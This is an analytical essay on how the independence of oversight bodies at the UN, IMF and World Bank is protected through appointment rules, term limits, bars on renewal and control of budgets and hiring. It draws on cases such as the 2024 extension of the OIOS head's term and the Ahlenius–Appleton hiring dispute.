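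In the UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions* (2025), members asked the Secretary-General to keep applying the 1994 resolution in full to future appointments. Guterres had already sought an extension for Ndiaye through the United Nations' *Extension of the appointment of the Under-Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services* (2024), and the search for a successor followed in 2026. It is unclear who holds the post now. If Guterres makes the appointment before stepping down in December 2026, the new head will serve almost the whole term under a Secretary-General who had no part in the choice. That would be useful, though it would happen by chance, and a founding document could arrange it deliberately by starting the two terms in different years.

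### Removal for cause

The Secretary-General can remove the head of OIOS only for cause and with the support of the member states, who cannot dismiss the head without the Secretary-General. The weak point in this protection is that the 1994 terms do not define "cause" or specify who would establish it. OIOS normally investigates misconduct at the UN, but it could hardly investigate its own head.

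The best evidence that the rule works comes from Ahlenius, a former auditor-general of Sweden. When Ban took office in 2007, he replaced the senior officials he had inherited from Kofi Annan. Ahlenius told the news agency IPS that she was the only under-secretary-general he did not remove, because she owed her appointment to the General Assembly (*UN Falling Apart Under ‘Ban Ki-Who’*, 2011).

Ahlenius's account warrants some caution because she had just published a book attacking Ban, who dismissed her criticisms as unfounded. She also overstated her independence when she told IPS that she was not under the Secretary-General's authority, since the 1994 terms place the office there. The Assembly had approved her appointment rather than made it.

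Still, the central claim is plausible. A new Secretary-General can routinely replace other senior officials, but he would have to explain to the Assembly why he was removing the head of OIOS. That protects against routine turnover. Ahlenius keeping her post in 2007 is weaker evidence of protection against a Secretary-General who badly wants someone gone, because there is no particular reason to think that Ban wanted this then. Their relations later became very bad, including over whom she could hire, but she served until July 2010. This is better evidence, because by then Ban had a motive to remove her.

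### The IMF Board chooses one of its own

IMF management has no part in choosing or dismissing the director of the IEO, so a Managing Director who dislikes an evaluation has no direct way to punish its author. The Board does, because it can dismiss the director without cause. Even if the Board never uses this power, the possibility of dismissal may make a director cautious when evaluating the Board's own decisions.

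The present director, Pablo Moreno, came from the Board. Bretton Woods Project's *IMF’s Independent Evaluation Office appoints new director and releases 2023 work plan* reports that the Board announced the choice in October 2022, when Moreno had been an executive director for almost two years, representing Spain, Mexico, Colombia and four Central American countries. He was to succeed Charles Collyns when the latter's term expired at the end of April 2023.

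Appointing a former executive director has some advantages. Such a person knows how the Board reaches its decisions, including parts that the minutes don't record, and can talk to its members as a former colleague. This helps because the IEO can only make recommendations and needs directors to listen. But Moreno also had to evaluate decisions in which he had taken part and judge people he had recently worked with. And if directors come to see the IEO as a possible next job, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the colleagues who will choose its head.

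The IEO's evaluation of exceptionally large loans is a rough test of Moreno's independence. It covered a period that included his time on the Board, and the office published its critical findings under his leadership, so his background evidently did not prevent an unwelcome report. The choice of subject is weaker evidence in his favour, because the evaluation was already in the office's 2023 work plan before he took over.

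One critical report does not settle the matter, because nobody outside can compare it with the report a complete outsider would have written. A waiting period of a few years between leaving the Board and leading the IEO would remove most of the difficulty, but it would also rule out some good candidates, probably including Moreno. An alternative that would keep them eligible is to have someone else sign off on any evaluation of decisions in which the director took part.

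A rule allowing removal only for cause would limit the Board even less. The Board would still choose the director and could still remove one who was corrupt or incapable. It would lose only the power to dismiss a director over what he or she wrote.

### The World Bank President's choice

The World Bank (2026) announced on 29 April that Maria Thestrup would become Vice President of Integrity, the head of INT. Thestrup is a Danish lawyer who had been chief ethics, risk and compliance officer at Gavi, an international body that finances vaccines. She replaced Lisa Rosen, who had been acting head since January. The Bank did not say in the announcement who had chosen Thestrup or whether the Board was involved.

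The closest thing to a public rule is the right of the World Bank's Audit Committee to take part in the selection and to be consulted before an early removal. Consultation offers some protection, because a President who wanted to dismiss an inconvenient investigator would have to tell several directors first. But the President can go ahead despite the committee's objections, whereas the UN Secretary-General needs the General Assembly's approval.

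Thestrup's background is reassuring because she came from outside the Bank and had spent a career in this kind of work. But relying on a President's good judgment is risky, since the next President may have less of it. If the Board had needed to approve the appointment under Paul Wolfowitz, he would have had to defend in advance letting INT's head keep the title of Counselor to the President, and the directors could have made her giving it up a condition of their approval.

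The strongest objection to Board approval is that directors might protect their governments' projects by blocking a candidate with a reputation for toughness. That risk is real but smaller than the risk of showing directors individual case files, because appointments come up only every few years and directors cannot know in advance which countries' projects will be under investigation. If the President's choice stood unless a majority of the Board voted against it, a few governments would find it harder to block a candidate.

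### One head or a panel

OIOS, INT and the IEO each have a single head. By contrast, the World Bank has long used a three-member Inspection Panel for complaints from people who believe that a Bank project has harmed them. The Panel examines whether the Bank followed its own policies. It has received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*, an article republished by SAIIA, a South African research institute.

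In June 2026 the World Bank's Boards decided to combine the Inspection Panel with the Dispute Resolution Service and the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman. A single Vice President/Director General will lead the new mechanism, which will handle compliance, dispute resolution and advice. The aim is to simplify the process for complainants and reduce fragmentation, according to the Panel's *World Bank Announcement*.

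The Bank Information Center had condemned the Board for overruling the ombudsman on Cambodia. Yet in *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*, it accepted that a merger could make accountability more accessible and effective, provided that the Board wrote a policy protecting communities' access.

Simplicity is a good reason to merge the offices, but it does not settle who should lead them. A villager with a complaint needs one address to write to, and does not much care whether one person or three are in charge.

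The SAIIA article, written by legal academics who helped set up the original panel, argues for keeping a panel. It says that three members bring a wider range of regions and expertise, that having to agree improves their reports and makes them more credible, and that a group withstands pressure from management better than one person does. The article proposes a three-member panel to check compliance across the whole World Bank Group, with members appointed by the Board for staggered six-year terms. A separate dispute resolution office would have a single head, who would report to the President.

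The argument about pressure is the most important and is probably right, up to a point. Someone trying to suppress a finding would have to win over at least two people, any of whom might reveal the attempt. Staggered terms would also make it hard for any one President or Board to replace the whole panel at once. A panel would ease disputes like the one over Lapointe, because regions could share the seats instead of waiting five years for a turn.

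If the governing body can overrule a finding, as the Board did over Cambodia, it can overrule a panel of three as easily as a single head. It is less clear whether a panel would have coped better with the resignation that followed. The office can carry on when one of three members resigns, but the resignation attracts less attention.

Panels also have drawbacks. Three people who must agree may settle on something blander than any of them would have written alone, and when a case stalls, it is hard to know whom to blame. The SAIIA paper proposes that the chair decide which cases need the panel's attention, which implicitly concedes that a committee is a poor way to run an office day to day. Fraud investigators have to make quick decisions about searches and witnesses, and each additional person who knows about a case increases the risk of a leak. A panel therefore suits work that ends in a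 considered public judgment, such as a compliance review or an evaluation, better than it suits INT's work.

An office with a single head depends heavily on who is selected. The ombudsman's policy had required civil society representatives on the committee that chose its head. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger*, written by Dustin Schäfer of the campaign group Urgewald, reports that the task force advising on the merger wanted civil society to take part in choosing the new head as well. Within a week of the announcement, Accountability Counsel (2026) and 59 other organizations pressed the Bank for an open process. Schäfer was suspicious of how the Board had handled the process so far, because it released the task force's final report only after approving the merger.

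These groups have an interest in the outcome, because many of them help communities bring complaints. They are still useful on a selection committee because they are the only members who do not answer to either management or a government, though the Board might find their presence annoying for the same reason. An office that investigates fraud would need different outsiders, perhaps the heads of national audit offices from countries with no large project under investigation.

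The Bank's advertisement for the new post, *Director General, WBG Independent Accountability Mechanism*, gives a five-year term and a deadline of 3 September 2026. The World Bank (2026) announced in July that the Board had put Sabine Bernabè, who runs the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, in temporary charge of dispute resolution as well. This is a better stopgap than the UN's use of its Legal Counsel because Bernabè already leads an oversight office, but her evaluators could hardly assess the dispute resolution service while she runs it.

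## Setting the term and barring renewal

The UN limits the head of OIOS to one five-year term, and the IMF limits the director of the IEO to one six-year term, because a head who wanted a second term would have to stay in favour with whoever grants it. That would be the Secretary-General and the General Assembly at the UN, and the Executive Board at the IMF. An honest report may embarrass any of them. The head would feel pressure even without a threat, knowing who would make the decision and when.

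### What a damaging report costs its author

Suppose a second term is worth W to the head of an oversight office, and publishing a damaging report lowers the probability of getting it by d. Publishing then reduces the expected value of renewal to the head by d × W.

Suppose a second term would pay the head $1 million more over five years than the next best job. Publishing the report lowers the chance of renewal from 70 to 40 per cent, so d is 0.3 and the report costs its author an expected $300,000. Some people would publish anyway, out of duty or professional pride, and they are the right people for the job. But an organization that relies on this has to find such a person for every appointment.

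The head can also tone the report down. If the milder version would lower the chance of renewal by only five percentage points, its expected cost to the head would be $50,000, which is $250,000 less than that of the original. Toning reports down would probably do most of the harm, because outsiders may notice a missing report but will hardly ever see a first draft. The temptation would also grow during the term, since people may have forgotten a first-year quarrel by the fifth year.

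A bar on renewal makes W zero, so the $300,000 loss disappears however large d is. Nobody has to prove that a Secretary-General or a government applied pressure. The bar also removes the opposite temptation of writing an unfairly harsh report about an unpopular department to please the people who decide on renewal.

The head may still hope for another job afterwards. Suppose a senior management post in the same organization would be worth $400,000 to the head, and the report lowers the chance of getting it from 50 to 25 per cent. The report then costs the head an expected $100,000. A bar on renewal does not remove that loss and may make the problem worse, because a head who must leave after five years needs the next job sooner. This matters much less to someone of 62 than to someone of 45. Appointing people near the end of their careers is an easy partial remedy, although it excludes many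 good candidates.

### The IMF's ban on later staff jobs

Under the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's terms of reference, a director can never join the Fund's regular staff after their term ends. In the example, this ban would save the director the remaining $100,000.

The 1994 rules on appointing the head of OIOS contain no such ban, and people do move between oversight and management at the UN. Fatoumata Ndiaye had a background in audit, but her last post before she took over OIOS in 2019 was Deputy Executive Director for management at UNICEF, the UN children's agency, according to the United Nations. Such moves are not improper, and someone who has worked on both sides may well make a better auditor, but they show ambitious auditors that a management job is a possible next step.

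The IMF's ban covers only its regular staff, so a former IEO director can still take a seat on the Executive Board or a job with a member government. The IEO's first director, Montek Singh Ahluwalia, left in 2004 to become deputy chairman of India's Planning Commission. A director who hopes for a similar post has a reason to be lenient toward that government. The IMF can do little about this, since it cannot tell its members whom to employ, and few senior economists would take the IEO job if it ruled out later public service at home.

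The ban also applies only to the director. IEO employees who came straight from the Fund's staff have a right to return to their old job or an equivalent one after up to six years, unless the IEO dismissed them for poor work or misconduct. Employees from outside can apply to join the Fund after three years at the IEO. Many of the people who research and draft evaluations may therefore later work for the managers they evaluated.

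The right to return gives these employees some protection. A department cannot refuse to take back an evaluator it dislikes, though it can still pass that person over for promotion later. The protection is weakest for people whom the IEO promotes to B1, a managerial grade. If the Fund's Review Committee had not listed them as candidates before they joined the IEO, they go back to their old grade as soon as they return.

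Barring everyone at the IEO from returning to the Fund would make recruitment too difficult. The IEO needs some people who know how the Fund works, and few of them would give up a career there for three years of evaluation. A strict rule for the director, who answers for the report, and a looser one for the staff is a reasonable compromise. The IEO could tighten the staff rule slightly by keeping employees with a right of return off evaluations of their home departments.

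### How long the term should be

The UN Secretary-General, the World Bank's President and the IMF's Managing Director all serve renewable five-year terms. If the head of an oversight office also has a five-year term, the two terms can coincide exactly, so that the chief executive chooses the overseer at the start and both leave at the same time.

The IEO director's term is six years, one year longer than the Managing Director's. Whenever a director starts, the Managing Director's current term will end first, and the Board will have to reappoint the Managing Director or find another. A Managing Director who serves only one term therefore cannot count on outlasting a director who starts during it.

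But chief executives often get a second term, and an evaluator's six-year term can fall entirely within those ten years. Kristalina Georgieva became Managing Director in October 2019 and began a second term in October 2024. Pablo Moreno's six-year term at the IEO began in spring 2023 and should end in spring 2029. If Georgieva serves out her second term, Moreno will have spent his whole time at the IEO evaluating the Fund under one Managing Director.

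Only a term of more than ten years is sure to outlast two five-year terms. The United States Comptroller General, who runs the audit office that serves Congress, has a single fifteen-year term. A term that long makes a bad appointment very damaging, so it works only with a usable procedure for removing the officeholder.

Staggering the two terms is a less drastic option. If the overseer's five-year term starts halfway through the chief executive's, it overlaps at least two of the chief executive's terms, and often two different chief executives. The UN never planned such a pattern, but the dates of the OIOS heads' terms come close to it.

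| Head of OIOS | In office | Time served | Secretaries-General in that time | Next head started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl-Theodor Paschke (Germany) | 1994–1999 | About five years | Boutros-Ghali, Annan | 2000 |
| Dileep Nair (Singapore) | 2000–2005 | About five years | Annan | 2005 |
| Inga-Britt Ahlenius (Sweden) | 2005 to July 2010 | About five years | Annan, Ban | 13 September 2010, about two months later |
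| Carman Lapointe (Canada) | 13 September 2010 to 12 September 2015 | Five years | Ban | 14 December 2015, three months later |
| Heidi Mendoza (Philippines) | 14 December 2015 to 2019 | Under four years | Ban, Guterres | 25 October 2019 |
| Fatoumata Ndiaye (Senegal) | From 25 October 2019, with a term extended to 24 October 2026 | Seven years if she served to the end | Guterres | Not known |

Every other head of OIOS has served under two Secretaries-General. One was Ahlenius, who got the job under Annan and quarrelled openly with Ban. Her case fits the idea that overseers feel freer to challenge a chief executive who did not choose them, though one quarrel is not much evidence.

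No head of OIOS has had a second full term, but not every term has lasted the prescribed five years. Mendoza left more than a year early, which no rule on terms can prevent, and Ndiaye's term was extended by two years.

The handovers were also untidy. OIOS went a total of about five months without a permanent head during the 2010 and 2015 changes. United Nations records show that the Assembly took up Mendoza's appointment on 12 October 2015, a month after Lapointe's last day. The latest handover at the IMF's IEO went better because the Board announced its choice of Moreno six months before Charles Collyns's term expired.

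### The extension of 2024

Ndiaye's term was due to end on 24 October 2024. On 5 August, Guterres asked the Assembly to extend it by two years. In his note, published in Russian as *Продление срока назначения заместителя Генерального секретаря по службам внутреннего надзора* (United Nations, 2024), he quoted the 1994 single-term rule and requested an exception.

Guterres wanted Ndiaye to stay because reviews of OIOS were running late. The Assembly looks at the office's functions every five years and was due to do so in the session that opened in September 2024. Guterres had meant to give it a final report by the end of 2024, but the reviews behind the report would not finish in time. He now expected to deliver it later in that session or at the start of the next one, in the second half of 2025. He argued that Ndiaye should carry out the reviewers' recommendations and give OIOS continuity,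 and he praised her handling of an unprecedented rise in reports of misconduct.

The Assembly agreed to the extension on 13 September, at the second meeting of its new session. The UN General Assembly's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the General Assembly during its seventy-ninth session* (2025) calls the extension "exceptional" and states that it applies notwithstanding the 1994 resolution. It mentions no vote or objection. Under the original rule, a successor would have been in office by early December. Instead, Ndiaye went through OIOS's peacekeeping budget for the year from July 2025 with the UN's audit committee that month, according to the United Nations' *Independent Audit Advisory Committee Holds Sixty-Eighth Session, 3-6 December*.

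The closest thing to a protest came on 8 October 2024 in the Fifth Committee, where member states deal with the UN's budget and administration. Uganda spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that includes most UN members. The UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 2nd meeting* (2024) records the group's call for the 1994 resolution to be "fully, unselectively and effectively implemented, without exceptions". The Assembly had made an exception for Ndiaye less than four weeks earlier, and she had introduced her annual report at the same meeting where Uganda spoke.

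Uganda did not mention the extension, so the remark may have been a veiled complaint or just routine praise for the resolution. If the group did object, it did so late, since its members had enough votes to defeat the proposal in September.

Guterres's case was not very strong. The reviews were late because the Assembly, in the session that opened in September 2020, had accepted advice to run them one after another. The UN therefore had more than three years to foresee the clash. The note does not mention any search for a successor. A new head could also have carried out the recommendations, perhaps more willingly, with no record of their own to defend.

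Changing the head in the middle of a review delays the work, and the UN had left gaps at two of its previous three handovers. These reasons would justify an extension of some months, perhaps a year. But the extension ran until October 2026, although Guterres expected the report by the second half of 2025 at the latest.

The more serious problem is that management made the request. Guterres ran the Secretariat, which OIOS examines, and he proposed giving the head of OIOS two more years in the job. There is no sign that Ndiaye softened a report to get the extension, and she may never have expected it, but her successors know that management can request one.

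On the scale of the earlier example, two more years would be worth $400,000. Suppose a future head sees a 20 per cent chance of a similar offer, and a report that angers the Secretary-General would halve that chance. Publishing the report then costs the head an expected $40,000. This is much less than the $300,000 at stake with a renewable term, but the 1994 rule was supposed to reduce it to zero. The cost also falls on the reports that most need protection, those that anger the Secretary-General, because the Secretary-General decides whether to ask for the extension.

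### What the Assembly did afterwards

The Assembly returned to the subject in April 2025 with resolution 79/282. The Fifth Committee had approved the draft without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Concludes Resumed Session amidst Concerns Over Working Methods, Meagre Results*. The first of the resolution's two operative paragraphs reaffirms the five-year non-renewable term, and the second schedules the next review of OIOS for the Assembly's eighty-fourth session, which opens in 2029.

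The UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions 48/218 B, 54/244, 59/272* (2025) uses gentle wording, asking the Secretary-General to "continue to ensure" full implementation of the 1994 rules "in future appointments". The word "continue" implies that the rules are intact, and limiting the request to future appointments leaves Ndiaye's extension unchallenged. A later Secretary-General could also argue that the request does not cover extensions because they are not appointments. To prevent 2024 from becoming a precedent, members could have said that no future extension may exceed six months, or that management may not propose one.

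The IEO's rule is better on both points because it caps any extension at one year and gives management no part in the decision. OIOS has had the longer extension despite its stricter written rule. Governing bodies can usually waive their own rules, so the IMF's cap is not absolute either, but it means the IMF decides how much extra time is reasonable before anyone knows who will benefit.

The extension also upset the timing of the OIOS heads' terms, which happened to be staggered with those of the Secretaries-General. If Ndiaye had left on time, her successor could have served from October 2024 to October 2029, about two years under Guterres and three under the next Secretary-General. Instead, her extended term ended on 24 October 2026, and Guterres's last day is 31 December 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

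A head who started directly after Ndiaye would finish in October 2031, about two months before the next Secretary-General's first term ends. Guterres could at least have chosen that person. But the Secretary-General in office in 2031 would choose the following head and, if reappointed, would spend almost all of a second term under that person's scrutiny. If the current appointment slipped into 2027, the same thing would happen five years earlier. The Assembly could restore the stagger by giving one head a single term of seven or eight years, if it fixed the length before anyone applied.

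### A renewal fought in public

The UN's human rights chief, by contrast, has a renewable four-year term. The General Assembly gave Volker Türk a second term in July 2026, after a debate that shows what happens when a watchdog's job comes up for renewal.

Al-Monitor reports that Türk had criticized Russia's war in Ukraine and Israel's conduct in Gaza, and had called for investigations into deaths in US immigration custody. Russia, Israel and the United States all voted against him. The United States first tried to postpone the decision and lost by 63 votes to 27, with 47 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights*. Russia's bid for an 81-day extension then lost by 71 to 19, with 52 abstentions.

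The US delegate called the reappointment "classic UN cronyism" and described it as an outgoing Secretary-General's deal to reward an old friend. Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet, quotes the delegate as threatening to "immediately reassess our engagement, participation, and funding". The renewal date gave Washington an obvious occasion for this threat.

Some governments had reasons other than retaliation for not supporting the renewal. Peru abstained because the renewal could limit the next Secretary-General's room for manoeuvre, and Ecuador, Iran and Paraguay regretted that delegations had not had more time. Another drawback of renewal is that a government that wants to punish a critic can vote alongside governments with honest doubts about procedure, and outsiders may struggle to tell them apart.

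Türk's reappointment suggests that offending a powerful state need not do an official much harm. An angry government has only one vote in the whole Assembly, and only ten governments voted against him, so d in the model was small. But his case doesn't show that renewal is harmless for human rights chiefs in general. In the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *General Assembly*, the US delegate points out that only one earlier holder of the post had been reappointed, and then for just two years. Some of the others may have been denied another term for speaking out, and some may have wanted to leave.

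The result is even less reassuring for an auditor. Türk mainly scrutinizes governments, and he needed the Secretary-General to propose him. The head of OIOS mainly examines the Secretary-General's own staff. If that post were renewable in the same way, an incumbent who offended a government might lose a vote or two, but an offended Secretary-General could prevent the vote altogether by not proposing renewal. An auditor who won renewal would also face a more damaging charge of cronyism, because the supposed friend would be the person under audit.

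International courts have the same difficulty, since a judge who hopes for another term may need the support of a government that appears in court. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights used to serve renewable six-year terms, but since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term. Judges of the International Criminal Court also generally serve nine years without re-election, while judges of the International Court of Justice can still be re-elected. The European change combined a bar on renewal with a longer term, and it would be sensible for oversight offices to do the same.

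### The price of a single term

The most obvious drawback of barring renewal is the loss of experience. If a new head needs a year to learn the organization, that year takes up a fifth of a single five-year term but would take up only a tenth of two consecutive terms. A single seven-year term would reduce the share to a seventh without anyone having to ask for renewal.

Much of the IEO's knowledge is held by its staff, and its rules help the office retain them. Employees can stay for twelve years, or longer if the director judges their work exceptional. A director can also extend their appointments up to two years past the end of the director's own term. Since an IEO evaluation has typically taken nearly two years, staff who start one under an outgoing director can finish it under the next.

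A second drawback is that the head has less influence in the final year. Managers who dislike a recommendation may decide to wait for a new head who cares less about it. OIOS had 1,209 recommendations outstanding in June 2024, and about a quarter of them were more than two years old. Some recommendations take years to carry out, so not all of these were cases of stalling. But a manager who received an unwelcome one late in a head's fourth year would have had a fair chance of delaying it until that head left.

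This matters less for an auditor than for a politician, whose influence depends on being able to do favours later. An auditor has the same right to see files and issue reports in the last month of a term as in the first. The head of an oversight office may even be most candid in the last year, provided that he or she isn't looking for a job with the people the office examines.

The best argument for renewal is that it rewards good work. A bar on renewal protects a lazy head as much as a brave one, and a governing body that has chosen badly must wait for the term to end or find grounds for dismissal. But the people who would judge the head's work are the ones who suffer when it is done well. A Secretary-General might renew an auditor for sound findings or for tactful omissions, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Published assessments by an audit committee would put some pressure on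 a lazy head without giving management a say in who stays.

A longer single term would better provide the continuity that Guterres gave as his reason for keeping Ndiaye. If the UN believes that five years is too short, it can give the next head seven from the start. That is as long as Ndiaye's extended term, but the head would not owe the last two years to the Secretary-General.

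## Protecting the budget and the power to hire

The head of an oversight office may have a fixed term and protection against dismissal and still get little done, because other people control the office's budget and sometimes its hiring. Managers who want less scrutiny can ask for a smaller budget for the office, withhold money the governing body has approved, or leave posts empty. The office loses investigators whether or not the shortage is deliberate, and outsiders will struggle to recognize interference, because organizations do run short of money and recruitment is often slow.

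### Who can cut the budget

OIOS's regular budget is one section of the Secretary-General's budget for the whole UN. The Secretariat's budget division, which is part of management, sends that section to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee. The Committee compares it with OIOS's work plan and advises the General Assembly through the ACABQ, which also examines the grades of posts and other spending. Member states then negotiate in the Fifth Committee, and the full Assembly adopts the budget.

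The Secretary-General can therefore cut OIOS's budget by proposing less, and the Assembly can cut it by approving less. The two advisory committees can only recommend. In the peacekeeping budget for the year from July 2024, OIOS asked for 11 positions to strengthen its investigations and got eight, according to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee (2024).

The Committee is useful mainly because it can show the Assembly how far a budget falls short of what the work requires. OIOS wants to evaluate each of the UN's 162 subprogrammes once every eight years, or about 20 a year. A team of two completes 1.33 evaluations a year, so OIOS would need 15 teams, or 30 people. For 2025, it expected to have 15 people, enough for about ten evaluations a year. At that rate, evaluating every subprogramme would take 16 years, and evaluating only the 93 that OIOS has identified as higher-risk would take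 about nine.

OIOS also gets money from outside the regular budget. Lynch (2010), in *Departing U.N. Official Calls Ban's Leadership 'deplorable' in 50-page Memo*, noted that OIOS depended on the departments it oversaw for much of its funding and administrative support. This funding gives those departments some influence over how many audits they face, even if they never use it.

The IEO's budget takes a much shorter route. The Executive Board approves it separately from the rest of the IMF's budget, and only the Board can cut it, so management cannot trim the request to make room for its own priorities. This protects the IEO well from a Managing Director who resents its work, but offers no protection if the Board does.

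INT has the weakest position of the three because it is funded from the World Bank's own budget. Management can reduce INT's share while preparing that budget, and the Board can reduce the total. Since the Audit Committee's terms of reference do not provide for approving INT's budget, a President could shrink the office without the directors voting separately on its funding.

A new organization could prevent this by handling budget requests the way the UN handles OIOS's reports. The governing body would receive the oversight head's request unaltered, and management could attach its objections separately, so it would have to argue for any cut openly.

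### When approved money does not arrive

The Assembly's approval does not guarantee that OIOS can spend the money, because member states often pay late. IISD reports that they owed the UN $1.586 billion on 1 December 2025, of which $877 million was for 2025 and the rest for earlier years.

The shortage has affected investigations most. A 2023 analysis found critical gaps in OIOS's investigative staff, and the Assembly approved additional positions. But OIOS's *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025) reports that hiring restrictions had kept the office from filling most of them. The UN80 proposal then called for cutting 13 investigation posts, so OIOS may end up with fewer investigators despite the Assembly's approval.

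OIOS's auditors issued 37 of the 41 reports they had planned for 2024, nine of them late, and carried the other four assignments into 2025. This is a modest shortfall for one year. More worryingly, OIOS aims to audit every high risk within three years but no longer has the resources to do so. A department that goes five years without an audit has more time to develop bad habits that an audit might have caught.

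Evaluators have had to collect more of their data remotely, which makes it harder to hear from the people UN programmes are supposed to help. They have also skipped some of the reviews that OIOS normally carries out three years after an evaluation to see whether its recommendations made a difference.

OIOS nevertheless reported no inappropriate limits on its scope that impeded its work or independence in the year to June 2025, and it reported the same for its work on peace operations in calendar 2025. Nobody had forbidden an audit or withheld a file. But governments cannot rely on such statements to judge whether an oversight office has enough staff. They need to ask separately how many approved posts are vacant and what work the office has dropped.

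The Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026. According to IISD, it largely followed António Guterres's proposal to cut the Secretariat's funding by 15 per cent and abolish 2,900 posts, almost 19 per cent of the total. The 15.5 per cent cut proposed for OIOS covers a different set of posts, but it gives no reason to think that Guterres singled out the office.

Even when OIOS is cut no more than other offices, it has less money to handle complaints of misconduct, which do not fall with the budget. It had a record number of cases in 2025. OIOS's share of the 2025 regular budget was about $26.3 million, so sparing it a 15 per cent cut would have cost only about $4 million, or roughly a tenth of one per cent of the UN's regular budget for 2026.

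The argument against exempting an oversight office from budget cuts is that auditors who tell everyone else to save money should have to save some too. An office with a safe budget may also grow complacent. One compromise is to tie its budget to the organization's average spending over three years. If spending fell by 15 per cent and stayed there, the office would lose 5 per cent in the first year, 10 per cent in the second and 15 per cent in the third. It would therefore be closer to full strength while the organization was adjusting to the cuts.

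A formula would not solve the cash problem, because a hiring freeze can leave posts empty even when the budget covers them. To solve it, the organization would have to pay the office's money into a separate account at the start of the year and exempt the office's posts from general hiring freezes.

### The fight over the director of investigations

OIOS's worst hiring dispute was over the appointment of a director of investigations and had little to do with money. Inga-Britt Ahlenius, then head of the office, spent almost two years trying to appoint Robert Appleton to the post. Appleton was a former US federal prosecutor who had led the Procurement Task Force, a temporary anti-fraud unit within OIOS.

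The rules seemed to favour Ahlenius. When Boutros Boutros-Ghali set up OIOS in 1994, he gave its head appointment powers similar to those of the heads of UN funds and programmes. A 1995 instruction extended these powers up to D-2, or director level. The United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Appleton v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2012) describes what happened next.

OIOS advertised the post in December 2007, and 73 people applied, five of them women. A panel chaired by Ahlenius interviewed four applicants in October 2008 and found that only Appleton met all the requirements. By then Ban Ki-moon had asked departments to submit at least three qualified candidates, including a woman, for any post at this level or above. A department that could not find a qualified woman had to explain in writing how it had searched.

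In November 2008 Ahlenius sent Appleton's name to the Senior Review Group, which checks senior appointments before the Secretary-General makes them. The group refused to endorse him. It complained that OIOS had put forward one man and no women, that all four interviewees had the same nationality, and that it saw no sign of wide advertising. Ahlenius replied the same day that OIOS had advertised in *The Economist* and *Le Monde*, but the group stood by its decision. Appleton's contract with the UN expired at the end of the year.

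OIOS advertised again in March 2009 and invited four more candidates to interview, two of them women. In June Ahlenius again recommended only Appleton, this time writing directly to Ban. The Senior Review Group asked OIOS to interview four other people picked by the human resources office. OIOS assessed their applications, decided that none qualified and did not interview them. The head of human resources replied that OIOS had wrongly disqualified three of them and had not properly evaluated the official already doing the job on an acting basis.

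The group would not endorse Ahlenius's list because it had only one candidate, and she refused to add more. In February 2010 the group told Ban that it could not make a recommendation, and he did not appoint anyone.

The number of names determined who made the choice. If OIOS submitted one name, Ban could only accept or reject it, whereas a list of three would let him choose the person who would investigate his own staff. Ahlenius could probably have ended the deadlock by adding two names, but she would have given up the power she was trying to defend.

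The Washington Times (2009) reported that about 80 OIOS jobs, a quarter of the total, were vacant. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Vacant posts in the Office of Internal Oversight Services* noted that all three OIOS divisions had only acting directors. Leaving a quarter of an office's posts vacant weakens it about as much as cutting its staff budget by a quarter, but doesn't require governments to vote.

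Governments put some of the blame on OIOS as well as Ban. According to the United Nations, a delegate who also spoke for Australia and New Zealand urged both Ban and Ahlenius to fill the posts, and Singapore's representative said the lack of progress reflected poorly on OIOS's management.

### What Ahlenius and Ban's officials said

Ahlenius left in July 2010 after sending Ban a 50-page memo, which soon reached the press. In *End of Assignment Report*, she argued that OIOS was "internal to the organization but not internal to its management". She wrote that nobody would trust its reports if the Secretary-General or his department heads could influence them. She accused Ban of undermining the office by blocking her appointments and, earlier, by trying to set up a rival investigations unit under his control. Lynch quotes her as calling his actions "not only deplorable, but seriously reprehensible".

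Ban's officials replied that independence in investigations did not exempt OIOS from the UN's hiring rules. They said that Ahlenius had not properly considered female candidates and that the final choice was Ban's. According to UN News' *Ban says constructive criticism welcome as he reviews accusations*, Catherine Pollard, the head of human resources, said OIOS had recently filled another senior post without trouble. Ahlenius had submitted three candidates for it, all women, and Ban had appointed the one she recommended.

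Pollard's example is good evidence that Ban was not trying to stop OIOS from hiring in general. It is less useful for explaining the Appleton case, in which Ahlenius complained that officials had turned a preference for three names into a requirement.

Angela Kane, the head of management, said that the memo contained many inaccuracies and was one person's opinion. At the United Nations' *Press Conference on Leaked Internal Memo by Outgoing Under-Secretary-General* (2010), she firmly denied that Ban had tried to create a second investigations unit and said the idea came from the 2005 World Summit. Vijay Nambiar, Ban's chief of staff, had told Lynch that the new unit was meant to strengthen the fight against corruption. The two officials' answers are hard to reconcile, though they may have been describing the same proposal in different terms.

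### What the judges decided

Appleton took the UN to its Dispute Tribunal, the court that hears complaints from staff. In August 2012 the judge ruled largely in Ahlenius's favour on the selection itself. The judge found that OIOS had advertised widely enough and that Ahlenius had given the written explanation that Ban's policy required for an exception. A senior human resources official had sat on the first interview panel, whose decision was unanimous. The judge also found that the Senior Review Group had acted unlawfully in both rounds, first by treating three names as compulsory and then by judging the candidates' merits, which was OIOS's job.

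Awkwardly for Ahlenius, the judge also found that the 2007 requirements for the post appeared "tailor made" for someone with Appleton's background. A 2004 advertisement had asked for 20 years' experience with white-collar crime. The 2007 version asked for only 15 but added at least ten years as a prosecutor with a national authority. Appleton had 19 years of relevant experience, 13 of them as a federal prosecutor. The review group and human resources had not objected to the criteria at the time, so the judge did not let the UN rely on this point. But the apparent tailoring is a fair reason to want someone outside the office to check its appointments.

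On the central question, the judge held that the power to appoint a director had belonged to the head of OIOS, but that Ahlenius had given it up by sending the case to the Senior Review Group and then to Ban. Once she had done that, Ban was entitled not to appoint anyone.

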